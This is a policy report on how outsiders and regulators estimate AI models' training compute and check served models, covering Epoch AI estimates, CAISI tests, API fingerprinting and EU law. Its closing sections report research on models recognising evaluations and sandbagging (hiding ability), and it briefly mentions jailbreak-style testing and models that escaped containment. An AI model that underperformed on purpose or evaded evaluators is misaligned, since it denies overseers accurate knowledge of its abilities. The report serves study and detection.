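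Critics doubted DeepSeek's account partly because of a claim about how many chips it had. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s but couldn't discuss them because of American export controls. That would be far more computing power than the V3 training run required. At 33% utilisation, those chips could have reached 10^25 FLOP in about a week. But even if DeepSeek had the chips, that isn't evidence that it used them to train V3.

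OpenAI told the Financial Times in the same month that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek distilling OpenAI's models, but gave no details. Distillation could explain why V3 was so good for its compute, but it would probably not change the model's legal status in Europe, where the compute used to generate the data counts but the compute used to train the teacher doesn't. With a teacher of 200 billion active parameters, DeepSeek would have had to generate about 17 trillion tokens, more than V3's whole reported training set, to push V3's total over 10^25 FLOP.

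### Known clusters, dates and budgets

When a developer doesn't publish a model's training token count or chip-hours, outsiders can sometimes work out which cluster it used and for how long. Epoch AI did this for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, partly by using satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona. Epoch estimated that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilisation, that implies between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

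Both results are above California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. But Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP puts GPT-4.5 at only 6.4 × 10^25, apparently because that estimate came from test scores. Epoch AI's estimates for the same model therefore fall on both sides of the threshold, depending on the method. The cluster estimate seems more trustworthy, because Epoch AI thought it had better evidence about the hardware and duration than about total FLOP. However, the cluster estimate assumes that the whole cluster was used to train one model.

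Developers that talk publicly about their hardware are easier to assess. Epoch AI rates its figure of 4.6 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok-3 as high-precision, based on the training time, the available hardware, and statements by xAI and Elon Musk. But a company that advertises a large cluster has a reason to exaggerate, so an estimate based on its announcements may be too high.

Training cost is another clue to how much compute a model used. After Anthropic suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, Epoch AI estimated that it took between 1.1 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million and 10^26 about $140 million, which is consistent with that estimate.

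A company's total spending is much less useful. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure from July to September 2026. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would have cost about 1.4% of that, so the total can't show whether Anthropic did one.

### Price, speed and test scores

The weakest methods need nothing from the developer except access to the model. For example, *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 cost $1.25 per million input tokens at launch. If OpenAI paid $2 per hour for each H100, ran them at 40% utilisation and didn't sell at a loss, the model would have at most about 450 billion active parameters, assuming two operations per parameter for each token. If computing made up only a fifth of the price, it would have about 90 billion.

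The outsider still has to guess the number of training tokens. Assuming 15 trillion tokens for the smaller model and 45 trillion for the larger, training compute could be between 8 × 10^24 and 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. That range includes both the European and Californian thresholds, and newer chips or a promotional discount would widen it.

Speed has similar problems as a guide to size. To write each token, the chips have to read the active parameters from memory, so a fast model is probably fairly small, unless its developer has spread the work over more chips. Speed also depends on the model's design. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the delay before GPT-5.6 began to answer grew with the square of the prompt's length, while for Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 it grew almost in proportion. An outsider who judged size from speed on long prompts could easily mistake that difference in design for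 a difference in size.

Test scores are the only one of these three clues that Epoch AI's documentation treats as a method. Epoch AI takes models with known training compute and fits a curve for each test, relating compute to score. It then reads off the compute that would match the score of an undisclosed model, and takes the median across all the tests. To check the method, Epoch AI left out models whose compute it knew and estimated them from their scores:

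| Model | Known training compute | Estimate from test scores |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP | 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 |

The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. Two of the models were just below the European threshold, and the method placed both above it. A regulator would most need reliable estimates for models this close to the threshold.

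The method is also becoming less useful. Newer models get better scores from the same compute, so Epoch AI compares a model only with others of similar efficiency. It declined to use scores for Gemini 2.0 Pro because that model came out later than the rest. Epoch AI doesn't use the method for reasoning models, because they do extra computing when they answer. The estimate would tend to be too high for a distilled model, and it would be too low if a developer made its model underperform on tests.

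Video generators have no standard tests. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 were trained with more than 10^25 FLOP because people preferred their videos to those of Meta's Movie Gen, which had used slightly less than that, and because OpenAI and Google had plenty of hardware. This is a reasonable guess about two rich companies, but it would be poor evidence for a legal claim.

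### GPT-5, where the developer disclosed almost nothing

*GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* lists GPT-5's architecture, training methods and training data as undisclosed. But OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* says the company trained the model on Microsoft Azure supercomputers, so a regulator would at least know which cloud provider to ask for records.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI had increased training compute roughly 100-fold with each previous numbered generation. It does not give a figure in FLOP.

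Until about September 2024, most language models used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, the stages that follow it. New methods for training reasoning models then made additional post-training so effective that a developer could get the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training achieve the performance that previously took $200 million and $2 million.

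Epoch AI thinks OpenAI applied these methods to a smaller model than GPT-4.5 because it was under pressure from competitors. Applying them to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time, experiments and post-training data than OpenAI had. This explanation is plausible, but no record of the training run supports it. Epoch AI calls the tenfold saving a rough estimate based on limited data.

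The comparison has no published range, but Epoch AI's other figures suggest how wide one would be. At the low end, the $22 million in the illustration would buy about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, assuming $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation. The high end is the top cluster estimate for GPT-4.5, 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Almost any figure in between would fit the claim that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5.

GPT-5 was therefore probably above the European threshold. Epoch AI reached the same conclusion about o1 and o3, OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, because OpenAI probably built them on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o and had enough hardware for training on that scale. Without OpenAI's records, outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-5 passed the Californian threshold. The comparison covers only the final training run.

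### What an uncertain estimate can justify

Suppose an outsider estimates that a model took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and the estimate could be off by up to a factor of three either way. The true figure could then be anywhere from 6.7 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The estimate is twice the European threshold, but the range extends well below it, so the regulator has good reason to ask the developer for its figures but no basis for finding that it broke the law.

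The table shows how the answer depends on the quality of the evidence. It uses the 90% ranges from Epoch AI's confidence labels and assumes that an estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a given factor, such as two.

| Label | Range around an estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP | Chance the model is above 10^25 | Lowest estimate that gives a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident (factor of 3) | 6.7 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^25 | 85% | 3 × 10^25 |
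| Likely (factor of 10) | 2 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^26 | 69% | 10^26 |
| Speculative (factor of 31) | 6.5 × 10^23 to 6.2 × 10^26 | 63% | 3.1 × 10^26 |

This is a demanding standard for the models that outsiders have already identified. Epoch AI's list, from mid-2025, contains 33 models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP. It labels nine of the estimates high-precision, 14 low-precision and ten speculative. If those labels correspond to the three ranges in the table, only four of the 33 have at least a 95% chance of being above the threshold: Grok-2, Grok-3, Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 4 Behemoth. (Behemoth was still in training, so its figure was preliminary.)

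A factor of three overstates the error for some models. For example, Nvidia published the parameter and token counts for Nemotron-4 340B, which give 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP with a much smaller error. A regulator should work out the range for each model from its inputs instead of relying on a general label, but the wide range seems right for the speculative entries.

Epoch AI named another 22 models that it believed were below 10^25 but couldn't confidently rule out. A regulator that questioned only the developers on the main list would never ask about these.

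Only two models on the list have estimates above 10^26. The estimate for Grok-3 is high precision, but the one for Claude Opus 4 is speculative, at 1.5 × 10^26 with a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. On another page, Epoch AI describes xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run to date, at about 5 × 10^26. Epoch AI also finds that training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so either growth has slowed sharply or developers have stopped disclosing enough for outsiders to identify the largest runs.

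### How many models a regulator should expect

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (April 2025), Kumar and Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. They expected 45 to 148 models to exceed 10^26 FLOP, with a median of 81. At the time, the counts were about 30 and 2, respectively.

The forecast assumes that total AI compute grows about 4.1-fold a year, with 30% to 40% of it used to train models for release. It then divides that training compute among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. If developers now put more of their compute into post-training or experiments, fewer new models could exceed the threshold than forecast.

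Epoch AI's mid-2025 list is too old to use as a current count. If the number grew at a steady percentage rate from 33 in mid-2025 to between 103 and 306 at the end of 2028, it would be about 55 to 85 now. This is only an interpolation, but it fits with Bertuzzi's report in April 2026 that tens of models were likely to pass the European threshold in the following months. A regulator could get a better number by downloading the current database and counting, if it also checked models with no compute estimate.

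For the higher threshold, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecast about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The 2027 figure ranged from about 10 to 80 across the paper's scenarios. These numbers are broadly compatible with Kumar and Manning's, but both forecasts use the same Epoch AI database, so any errors in it could affect both.

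None of these forecasts is a count of regulated models. Kumar and Manning note that some models above the threshold will never be on sale in Europe, and it is unclear whether the law treats image and video generators as general-purpose models. On the other hand, companies that modify someone else's model may have duties of their own. Epoch AI counts only publicly known models, so it would miss a teacher model that its developer never announced. It also treats DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as one model because they share a base.

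Most of the growth comes from keeping the thresholds fixed while training runs get larger. Kumar and Manning also made forecasts for a moving threshold, which would cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. Their median forecast was 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, so the workload would hardly grow. But the regulator would need a good estimate of the compute used in the largest training run in the world, which the developer may not have disclosed.

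## Testing a public model against its developer's declaration

Anyone who can use a model can test it without the developer's help. Such tests can't measure training compute, and Epoch AI's estimates of compute from test scores are rough. But if a model performs far better than its declared training compute would suggest, a regulator has a reason to ask the developer how it achieved that. In the EU, tests also matter because the Commission can classify a model as a systemic risk based on what it can do, regardless of how much compute was used to train it.

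Some of the best-documented tests come from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and has evaluated a series of Chinese models since 2025.

### What each level of access allows

| Access | What a tester can do | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Online interface | Put questions to the model and score its answers | The number of parameters; any change the developer makes between tests |
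| Downloaded parameters | Run one fixed version on the tester's own machines and count its parameters | Training tokens and chip-hours |
| Internal access | Test unreleased models, read logs and documents, question staff | Whatever the developer holds back |

Testers can evaluate an open-weight model without the developer's cooperation. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own cloud servers rather than through Z.ai's online service, according to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI warned that tests run through that service might give different results.

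Closed models are harder to test. A provider's terms of service usually forbid customers to bypass safeguards, extract the model's parameters or use its answers to build a competitor, and let the provider suspend an account. Ordinary exam questions break none of these rules, but a test of hacking or biology can look like the misuse the rules are meant to stop, so an independent tester could lose the account halfway through. Even a tester who keeps the account may get refusals instead of answers, and so underestimate the model. CAISI avoided this problem with three American models, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, by testing versions without their usual filters, which are not available to the public.

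The deepest of the three levels of access is "embedded evaluation", in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The AI Office will hold a workshop on it in January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*. Only this level could give a tester the logs needed to calculate training compute, but the developer would have to agree to it or a regulator would have to compel it.

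### How to run a fair test

An easy test can't separate strong models. On 30 problems in the style of a mathematics competition, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6%, Opus 4.8 97.1% and GPT-5.5 100%. The gaps were much wider on PortBench, in which a model has to rewrite software tools in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, Opus 4.8 60.7% and GPT-5.5 78.0%. CAISI built PortBench and keeps it private, so developers are less likely to have trained models on its questions.

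The tester then has to set the model up properly, because a poor set-up can make it look weaker than it is. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 in an 8-bit number format because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its users, and used the settings that Z.ai recommends. For the mathematics tests it also used a prompt from Z.ai, without which scores were 5% to 10% lower. To check its set-up, CAISI repeated two tests for which Z.ai had published scores, and reproduced the results.

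Long tasks also need a program that lets the model use tools, and a limit on how much the model may read and write. CAISI used a standard program and set the limit in weighted tokens:

Weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

CAISI allows a model one million weighted tokens for PortBench. A model that writes 200,000 tokens and reads 500,000 different ones, rereading them until its total input reaches 20 million, uses 715,000 of that budget. A larger budget can raise a score. CAISI thinks differences in budgets, prompts and tools probably explain why its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real programming problems, tend to be lower than other testers' scores. A regulator should therefore compare two models only if the same tester ran both in the same way.

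Every score also has a margin of error. If a model either solves or fails each task, the usual formula is:

Standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

- p is the share of tasks the model solved.
- n is the number of tasks.

GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% of 285 hacking puzzles, which gives a standard error of 2.9 percentage points, the same as CAISI reports. Its true success rate on puzzles of this kind is probably between about 34% and 45%, a range of two standard errors on either side of the score. Repeating the same puzzles evens out the randomness in a model's answers, but it doesn't help if the puzzles happen to suit one model. To halve the standard error, a tester needs about four times as many puzzles.

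### Putting different tests on one scale

To combine its tests, CAISI uses item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for human exams. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A statistical program finds the models' abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI then converts ability into points, and every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, at 800 points, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at 999 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. On a task that V4 would solve half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

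The formula assumes that all the tasks measure one general ability, but models are better at some tasks than others. GLM-5.2's overall score was close to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, while its hacking score was close to that of Opus 4.6, from February 2026. A regulator worried about a particular dangerous skill should look at the tests of that skill rather than the overall score.

### What the tests of Chinese models found

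CAISI's first evaluation, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard tests. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. This safety result is useful to people considering the model, but a regulator can't use it to estimate training compute.

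The obvious criticism is that CAISI has a political reason to find Chinese models weak, because it is part of a department that promotes American industry. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed it to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as showing that "American AI dominates". Still, CAISI has also published findings that favour a Chinese model. In 2025 it found that an American model cost 35% less to use than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but in 2026 it found V4 cheaper than its closest American counterpart on five of seven tests.

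One weakness of the V4 evaluation is that its result depends on how CAISI weighted the tests. V4 was about as good as two-month-old American models on the tests DeepSeek chose to report, but on CAISI's nine tests it was closest to OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had fixed its list of tests beforehand, so it didn't pick them to produce this gap. However, it gave equal weight to five fields, and tested V4 in two of them, hacking and abstract reasoning, with a single benchmark each. Those two benchmarks and PortBench therefore make up about half the total score, and they are the three tests on which V4 trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 points. On the other six, V4 was never more than 5 points behind and was ahead on four. Weighting all nine tests equally could reasonably give a shorter gap. Outsiders also can't repeat the two private tests, PortBench and part of the abstract-reasoning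 benchmark.

In July 2026, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the hacking skills of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 before Moonshot had released its parameters. The way K3 was hosted limited them to a few tests, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

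On ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks in which models try to exploit flaws in browser software, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. CAISI's own report from the same month had put GLM-5.2's score at 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9 points. Neither report explains the difference, which may come from a change in the set-up. A difference of that size is too small to account for K3's 8-point lead over GLM-5.2, but it might account for a lead of two or three points.

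UK AISI has also measured the gap between open and closed models. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes its finding that GLM-5.2 and V4 performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. Jack Clark, who writes the newsletter, is a co-founder of Anthropic. The more detailed results come from 70 tests of narrow hacking skills.

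| Tester | Chinese model | What the tests covered | Closest American model | Release of the American model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields | GPT-5 | August 2025 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | GPT-5.2 | December 2025 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | Opus 4.6 | February 2026 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | Opus 4.6 | February 2026 |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 | August and November 2025 |

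The two institutes agree about GLM-5.2's hacking ability, so CAISI is unlikely to have reached that result for political reasons. But the institutes work together, so their agreement is not fully independent confirmation.

### What a high score proves about compute

A high score on a hard test with questions the model hasn't seen before is good evidence that the model has the ability being tested. A low score is weaker evidence that the model lacks that ability, because a better prompt or a larger budget might have raised it, or the developer might have made the model underperform. Neither score shows how much compute the training took, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability with less compute.

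If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years:

Compute needed now = compute needed then / r^t

A common round figure for r is three. The estimate at the start, that better algorithms are worth a doubling of compute every nine months, gives an r of about 2.5. The example in the table is an ability that needed 3 × 10^25 FLOP two years ago, three times the European threshold.

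| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed now | Time until the requirement fell to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 14 months |
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^24 | 12 months |
| Fivefold | 1.2 × 10^24 | 8 months |
| Tenfold | 3 × 10^23 | 6 months |

It's hard to say which row fits late 2026, but DeepSeek-V3 offers a rough check on the earlier years. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. In December 2024, V3 was at least as good on most tests, with a reported training compute of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is a sixfold saving in 21 months, or about 2.8-fold a year. The true rate could be higher, since V3 was probably the better model, or lower, since its reported compute leaves out the training of R1, its teacher model. Reasoning models then brought the large saving in pre-training described in the previous section,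 so the rate since 2024 may well have been faster than threefold a year, and it probably hasn't been steady.

Even at the slowest rate in the table, a developer could truthfully declare 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a model as good as one that took 3 × 10^25 two years ago. A comparison with new models provides stronger evidence. If the model matches one that came out in the same month and took 10^26 FLOP, the developer is claiming 11 times the efficiency, equal to about 2.2 years of progress at threefold a year. That deserves an explanation, and distillation might be one. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) concluded that much of the apparent progress of Chinese models rests on abilities extracted from American ones. If that is right, a Chinese developer could truthfully declare a low figure for a strong model.

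The comparison also requires a reference model with a known compute figure, which the strongest models often lack. CAISI found V4 closest to GPT-5. The figures in the previous section put GPT-5's training compute between 1.6 × 10^25 and 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, eight months of progress would roughly halve what V4 needed, to between 8 × 10^24 and 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP. That range extends from below the European threshold to above the Californian one, so the test can't show whether V4 crossed either.

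### When ability alone can bring a model under EU law

An EU regulator may not need to determine how much compute a model was trained with. Article 51 of the AI Act (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Classification of general-purpose AI models as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*) classes a model as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with suitable technical methods, including benchmarks. Training compute above 10^25 FLOP creates only a presumption that the model has these capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, independent experts who advise the AI Office.

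According to the European Commission, capability evaluations count towards a decision to designate a model as having systemic risk, as do the number of users, how far the model can scale and its access to tools. Training compute still counts too. The legal list in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* begins with the number of parameters, the training data and the training compute, so a developer that declares a small compute figure could cite it as one reason against designation. Tests can also help in the opposite case, where a developer declares more than 10^25 FLOP but argues that its model isn't among the most advanced.

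Article 90 lets the scientific panel send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if the panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions in Article 51. The Commission may then use its powers to investigate. The alert must give reasons, so the panel needs evidence first. Independent tests of a public model are one of the few kinds of evidence it can get without the developer's cooperation.

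The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the rules for the panel. Members can start preparing an alert on their own initiative, but sending it should take at least a simple majority of the panel. With 60 members, that means 31 votes. To ask a developer for information, the member leading the work needs support from a third of the panel, or 20 members, and the AI Office can still refuse. These requirements protect developers from a single expert's hunch, but they could delay action on a model that is already on sale.

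The panel has had little time to use these powers. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts from August 2025 until its own powers began a year later. But the Commission appointed the panel only in June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), so the panel had no members to send alerts for the first ten of those twelve months.

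By late November 2026 the panel had held two regular meetings and contributed questions to the requests for information that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped containment. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* refers to the AI Office's first enforcement actions but mentions no alert or designation, which suggests that neither had happened yet.

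Outsiders cannot test a model that its developer never releases, such as a secret teacher model. Embedded evaluators might be able to test it, but someone would first have to know it existed.

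## Making sure the test reflects the model people use

A regulator learns little from even a careful test if the model behaves differently for customers. High scores help a developer sell its model, but low scores can help keep the model out of the EU's systemic-risk category, since the Commission can designate a model for its capabilities alone. The same company may want its model to look excellent at coding and unremarkable at hacking. It might therefore supply a special version for the test, or the model customers use might score below its ability.

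### When the tested version isn't the public one

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known case of a product that behaved differently under test. From 2008 to 2015, the company sold diesel cars with software that fully engaged the emissions controls only during official tests. West Virginia University and the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, exposed the problem by measuring emissions on ordinary roads, where they found nitrogen oxides at up to 35 times the American limit. Further work uncovered the software, and in September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of breaking the law.

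Testers could run the road tests without Volkswagen's help or any knowledge of how the software worked. But higher emissions on the road than in the lab didn't prove cheating on their own, because some other diesel cars showed the same pattern without any such software.

A milder case occurred in AI in April 2025 on LMArena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* recounts that a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second there. Meta had released a different version to the public. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. In these, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), Meta's entry consistently gave longer and more heavily formatted answers. When LMArena ranked the public version, it placed below rivals that were months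 old.

Meta replied that it often tries out different variants and had optimised this one for conversation. The model's name included "Experimental", and Neowin reported that an executive denied manipulating benchmark scores. LMArena's statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced, said Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The site then updated its policies. The two versions certainly differed, but it is less clear that Meta broke a rule, since LMArena complained only about how Meta had interpreted the site's policy.

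### Buying access like any other customer

Testers can come closest to checking the model people use by buying ordinary access without telling the seller who they are. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this with three unofficial resellers in *Real Money, Fake Models*, comparing eight models from each with the same models bought directly from the developers. They didn't contact the resellers, because that might have changed what the resellers served.

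They mainly used a fingerprinting program, which sends a model a set of chosen questions and finds the known model with the most similar answers. In 11 of 24 cases, the closest match wasn't the advertised model. One reseller's "GPT-4o-mini" most closely matched Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model.

To measure the program's errors, the researchers set up six services, three honest and three not. The program wrongly flagged honest services 3% of the time and missed substitutes 5% of the time. At that rate, 24 honest services would produce about one false positive, so random errors can't explain 11 flags. But the trial included only the kinds of substitution the researchers had already seen, and the program may do worse on others.

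A version with a matching fingerprint can also perform very differently from the real model. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the real model's fingerprint, yet they answered about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own service. The researchers couldn't establish why, but the resellers may have run the right model with poor settings.

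These results show that a regulator who buys through a reseller to stay anonymous could test the wrong model. They don't measure how often developers give testers a special version, because they cover only resellers. *KBF* (2026), which used a different kind of fingerprint, found 7 of 28 reseller services inconsistent with the official ones. Using an ordinary account with the developer is safer.

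The questions should look ordinary too, since a provider that recognised a famous benchmark could send those requests to a different model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) requires prompts that a provider can't tell apart from normal traffic.

### Asking the same thing over time

A single purchase shows only what a model was like that day. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 services hourly for more than four months. They sent each one the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it returned for the first token of its reply. These probabilities fluctuate even when the model hasn't changed, so the researchers looked for lasting shifts in the averages.

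The researchers found 37 suspected changes, but nobody confirmed any of them. Two of the providers they asked didn't reply, and two said they couldn't share details. In a separate trial on five small models they had altered themselves, the method scored a real change higher than no change about 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its main practical limit is that only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, return the probabilities it needs.

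*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that needs only the text of the replies. It uses prompts for which a model is almost equally likely to begin its reply with either of two words. Even a tiny change to the model can make one of those words disappear from its replies. Over 23 days, the researchers found eight lasting changes among 53 services. A public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the provider Together AI had replaced a 7-billion-parameter model with a different 14-billion-parameter one. The researchers found no suitable prompts for about a fifth of the services they tried.

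A regulator enforcing a compute threshold has a particular reason to watch for changes, because in the EU a developer's later training adds to the model's total. But both methods can detect a single step of fine-tuning, which adds almost no compute, and neither can distinguish such a step from a software update. An alert can prompt the regulator to ask about a change, but only the developer's logs can show how much compute it took.

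### Do two services run the same model?

A model usually words its answer differently each time, so a tester can't tell whether two sources run the same model by looking for identical replies. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected many answers to the same prompts from two sources and counted the positions at which pairs of answers differed. If answers from different sources differ more than answers from the same source do, the sources probably aren't running the same model in the same way.

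Of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, 11 failed this test, which used Meta's published parameters as the reference. Each audit cost less than $1. In simulations with known alterations, such as compression, the test's median detection rate was 77%, with about ten answers to each of 25 prompts and a 5% false-alarm rate.

The test has two serious weaknesses, according to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025). When a substitute model wrote only a fifth of the answers, the test did no better than chance. It could also give false results when two services ran the same model with different software.

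Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, try to deal with both problems. They run the published model on their own machines and calculate how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it:

z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²)

- s is the surprise of each token, meaning minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it.
- H is the average surprise to expect at that point in the answer.
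- σ² is the variance of that surprise.

The sums run over all the tokens in the answer. An answer typical of the model scores near zero, and one above 3 is very unusual for it. Legitimate differences in settings tend to shift all the scores together, whereas a substitute model produces individual answers with unusually high scores. The researchers correct for the common shift, then count the answers that still score above 3. They flag a service if the count out of 200 answers exceeds a threshold, which ranges from five to eight depending on the model and the length of the answers.

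The method's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 services that ran the advertised model. When a substitute model wrote one answer in ten, the method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. In the worst set-up, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, the detection rate was at most 7%, even when the substitute wrote a quarter of the answers. The method also flagged one service in 79% to 99% of audits because, according to its documentation, that service adds its own instructions to every conversation.

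Closed models have no published parameters to compare with, and the developer's own service can't be the reference because it is what the regulator is checking. The regulator could instead save a large set of answers during the official test, then send the same prompts to the public service from an anonymous account and compare the answers. It would have to allow for agreed differences, such as the missing filters on the American models that CAISI tested.

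A match isn't conclusive either. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites research in which a weaker model, after extra training, passed fingerprint tests as another model. It also points out that most methods fix the number of questions in advance, so the tester doesn't know how many are needed to reach a given error rate.

### Models that recognise a test

Even when the tested model is identical to the public one, it may do worse in tests than it could, and comparing versions won't reveal this. Researchers call such underperformance sandbagging, whether the developer designed the model to do it or the model does it by itself.

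A model that sandbags on its own has to recognise when it is being tested, and many models can. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that internal activity differed between test prompts and ordinary ones in all six models studied. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites a finding that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could recognise tests of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and often understood their exact purpose. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) says Anthropic has reported that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

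A model can recognise a test without cheating in it. The same paper cites a 2026 study in which reasoning models sometimes said they were being tested, but this had little effect on their behaviour. Other experiments have shown that models can score low on dangerous skills and normally on everything else when researchers tell them to. None of these studies describes a released model that lowered its scores to avoid a legal threshold.

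### Bringing out hidden ability with training

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to detect sandbagging, in which a model hides some of its ability. The two teams came from UK AISI, Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI. One team prepared five models, two that sandbagged and three honest ones with odd habits meant to mislead. The other team had 160 working hours to tell them apart by reading their answers, varying the prompts and examining their internal activity. It got one of the five right, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three honest models, whereas tossing a coin would have got two or three right on average.

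The second team then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Training on one correct worked example from the test restored the full ability of both sandbagging models. But training sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging, and the team finished with only two of five right.

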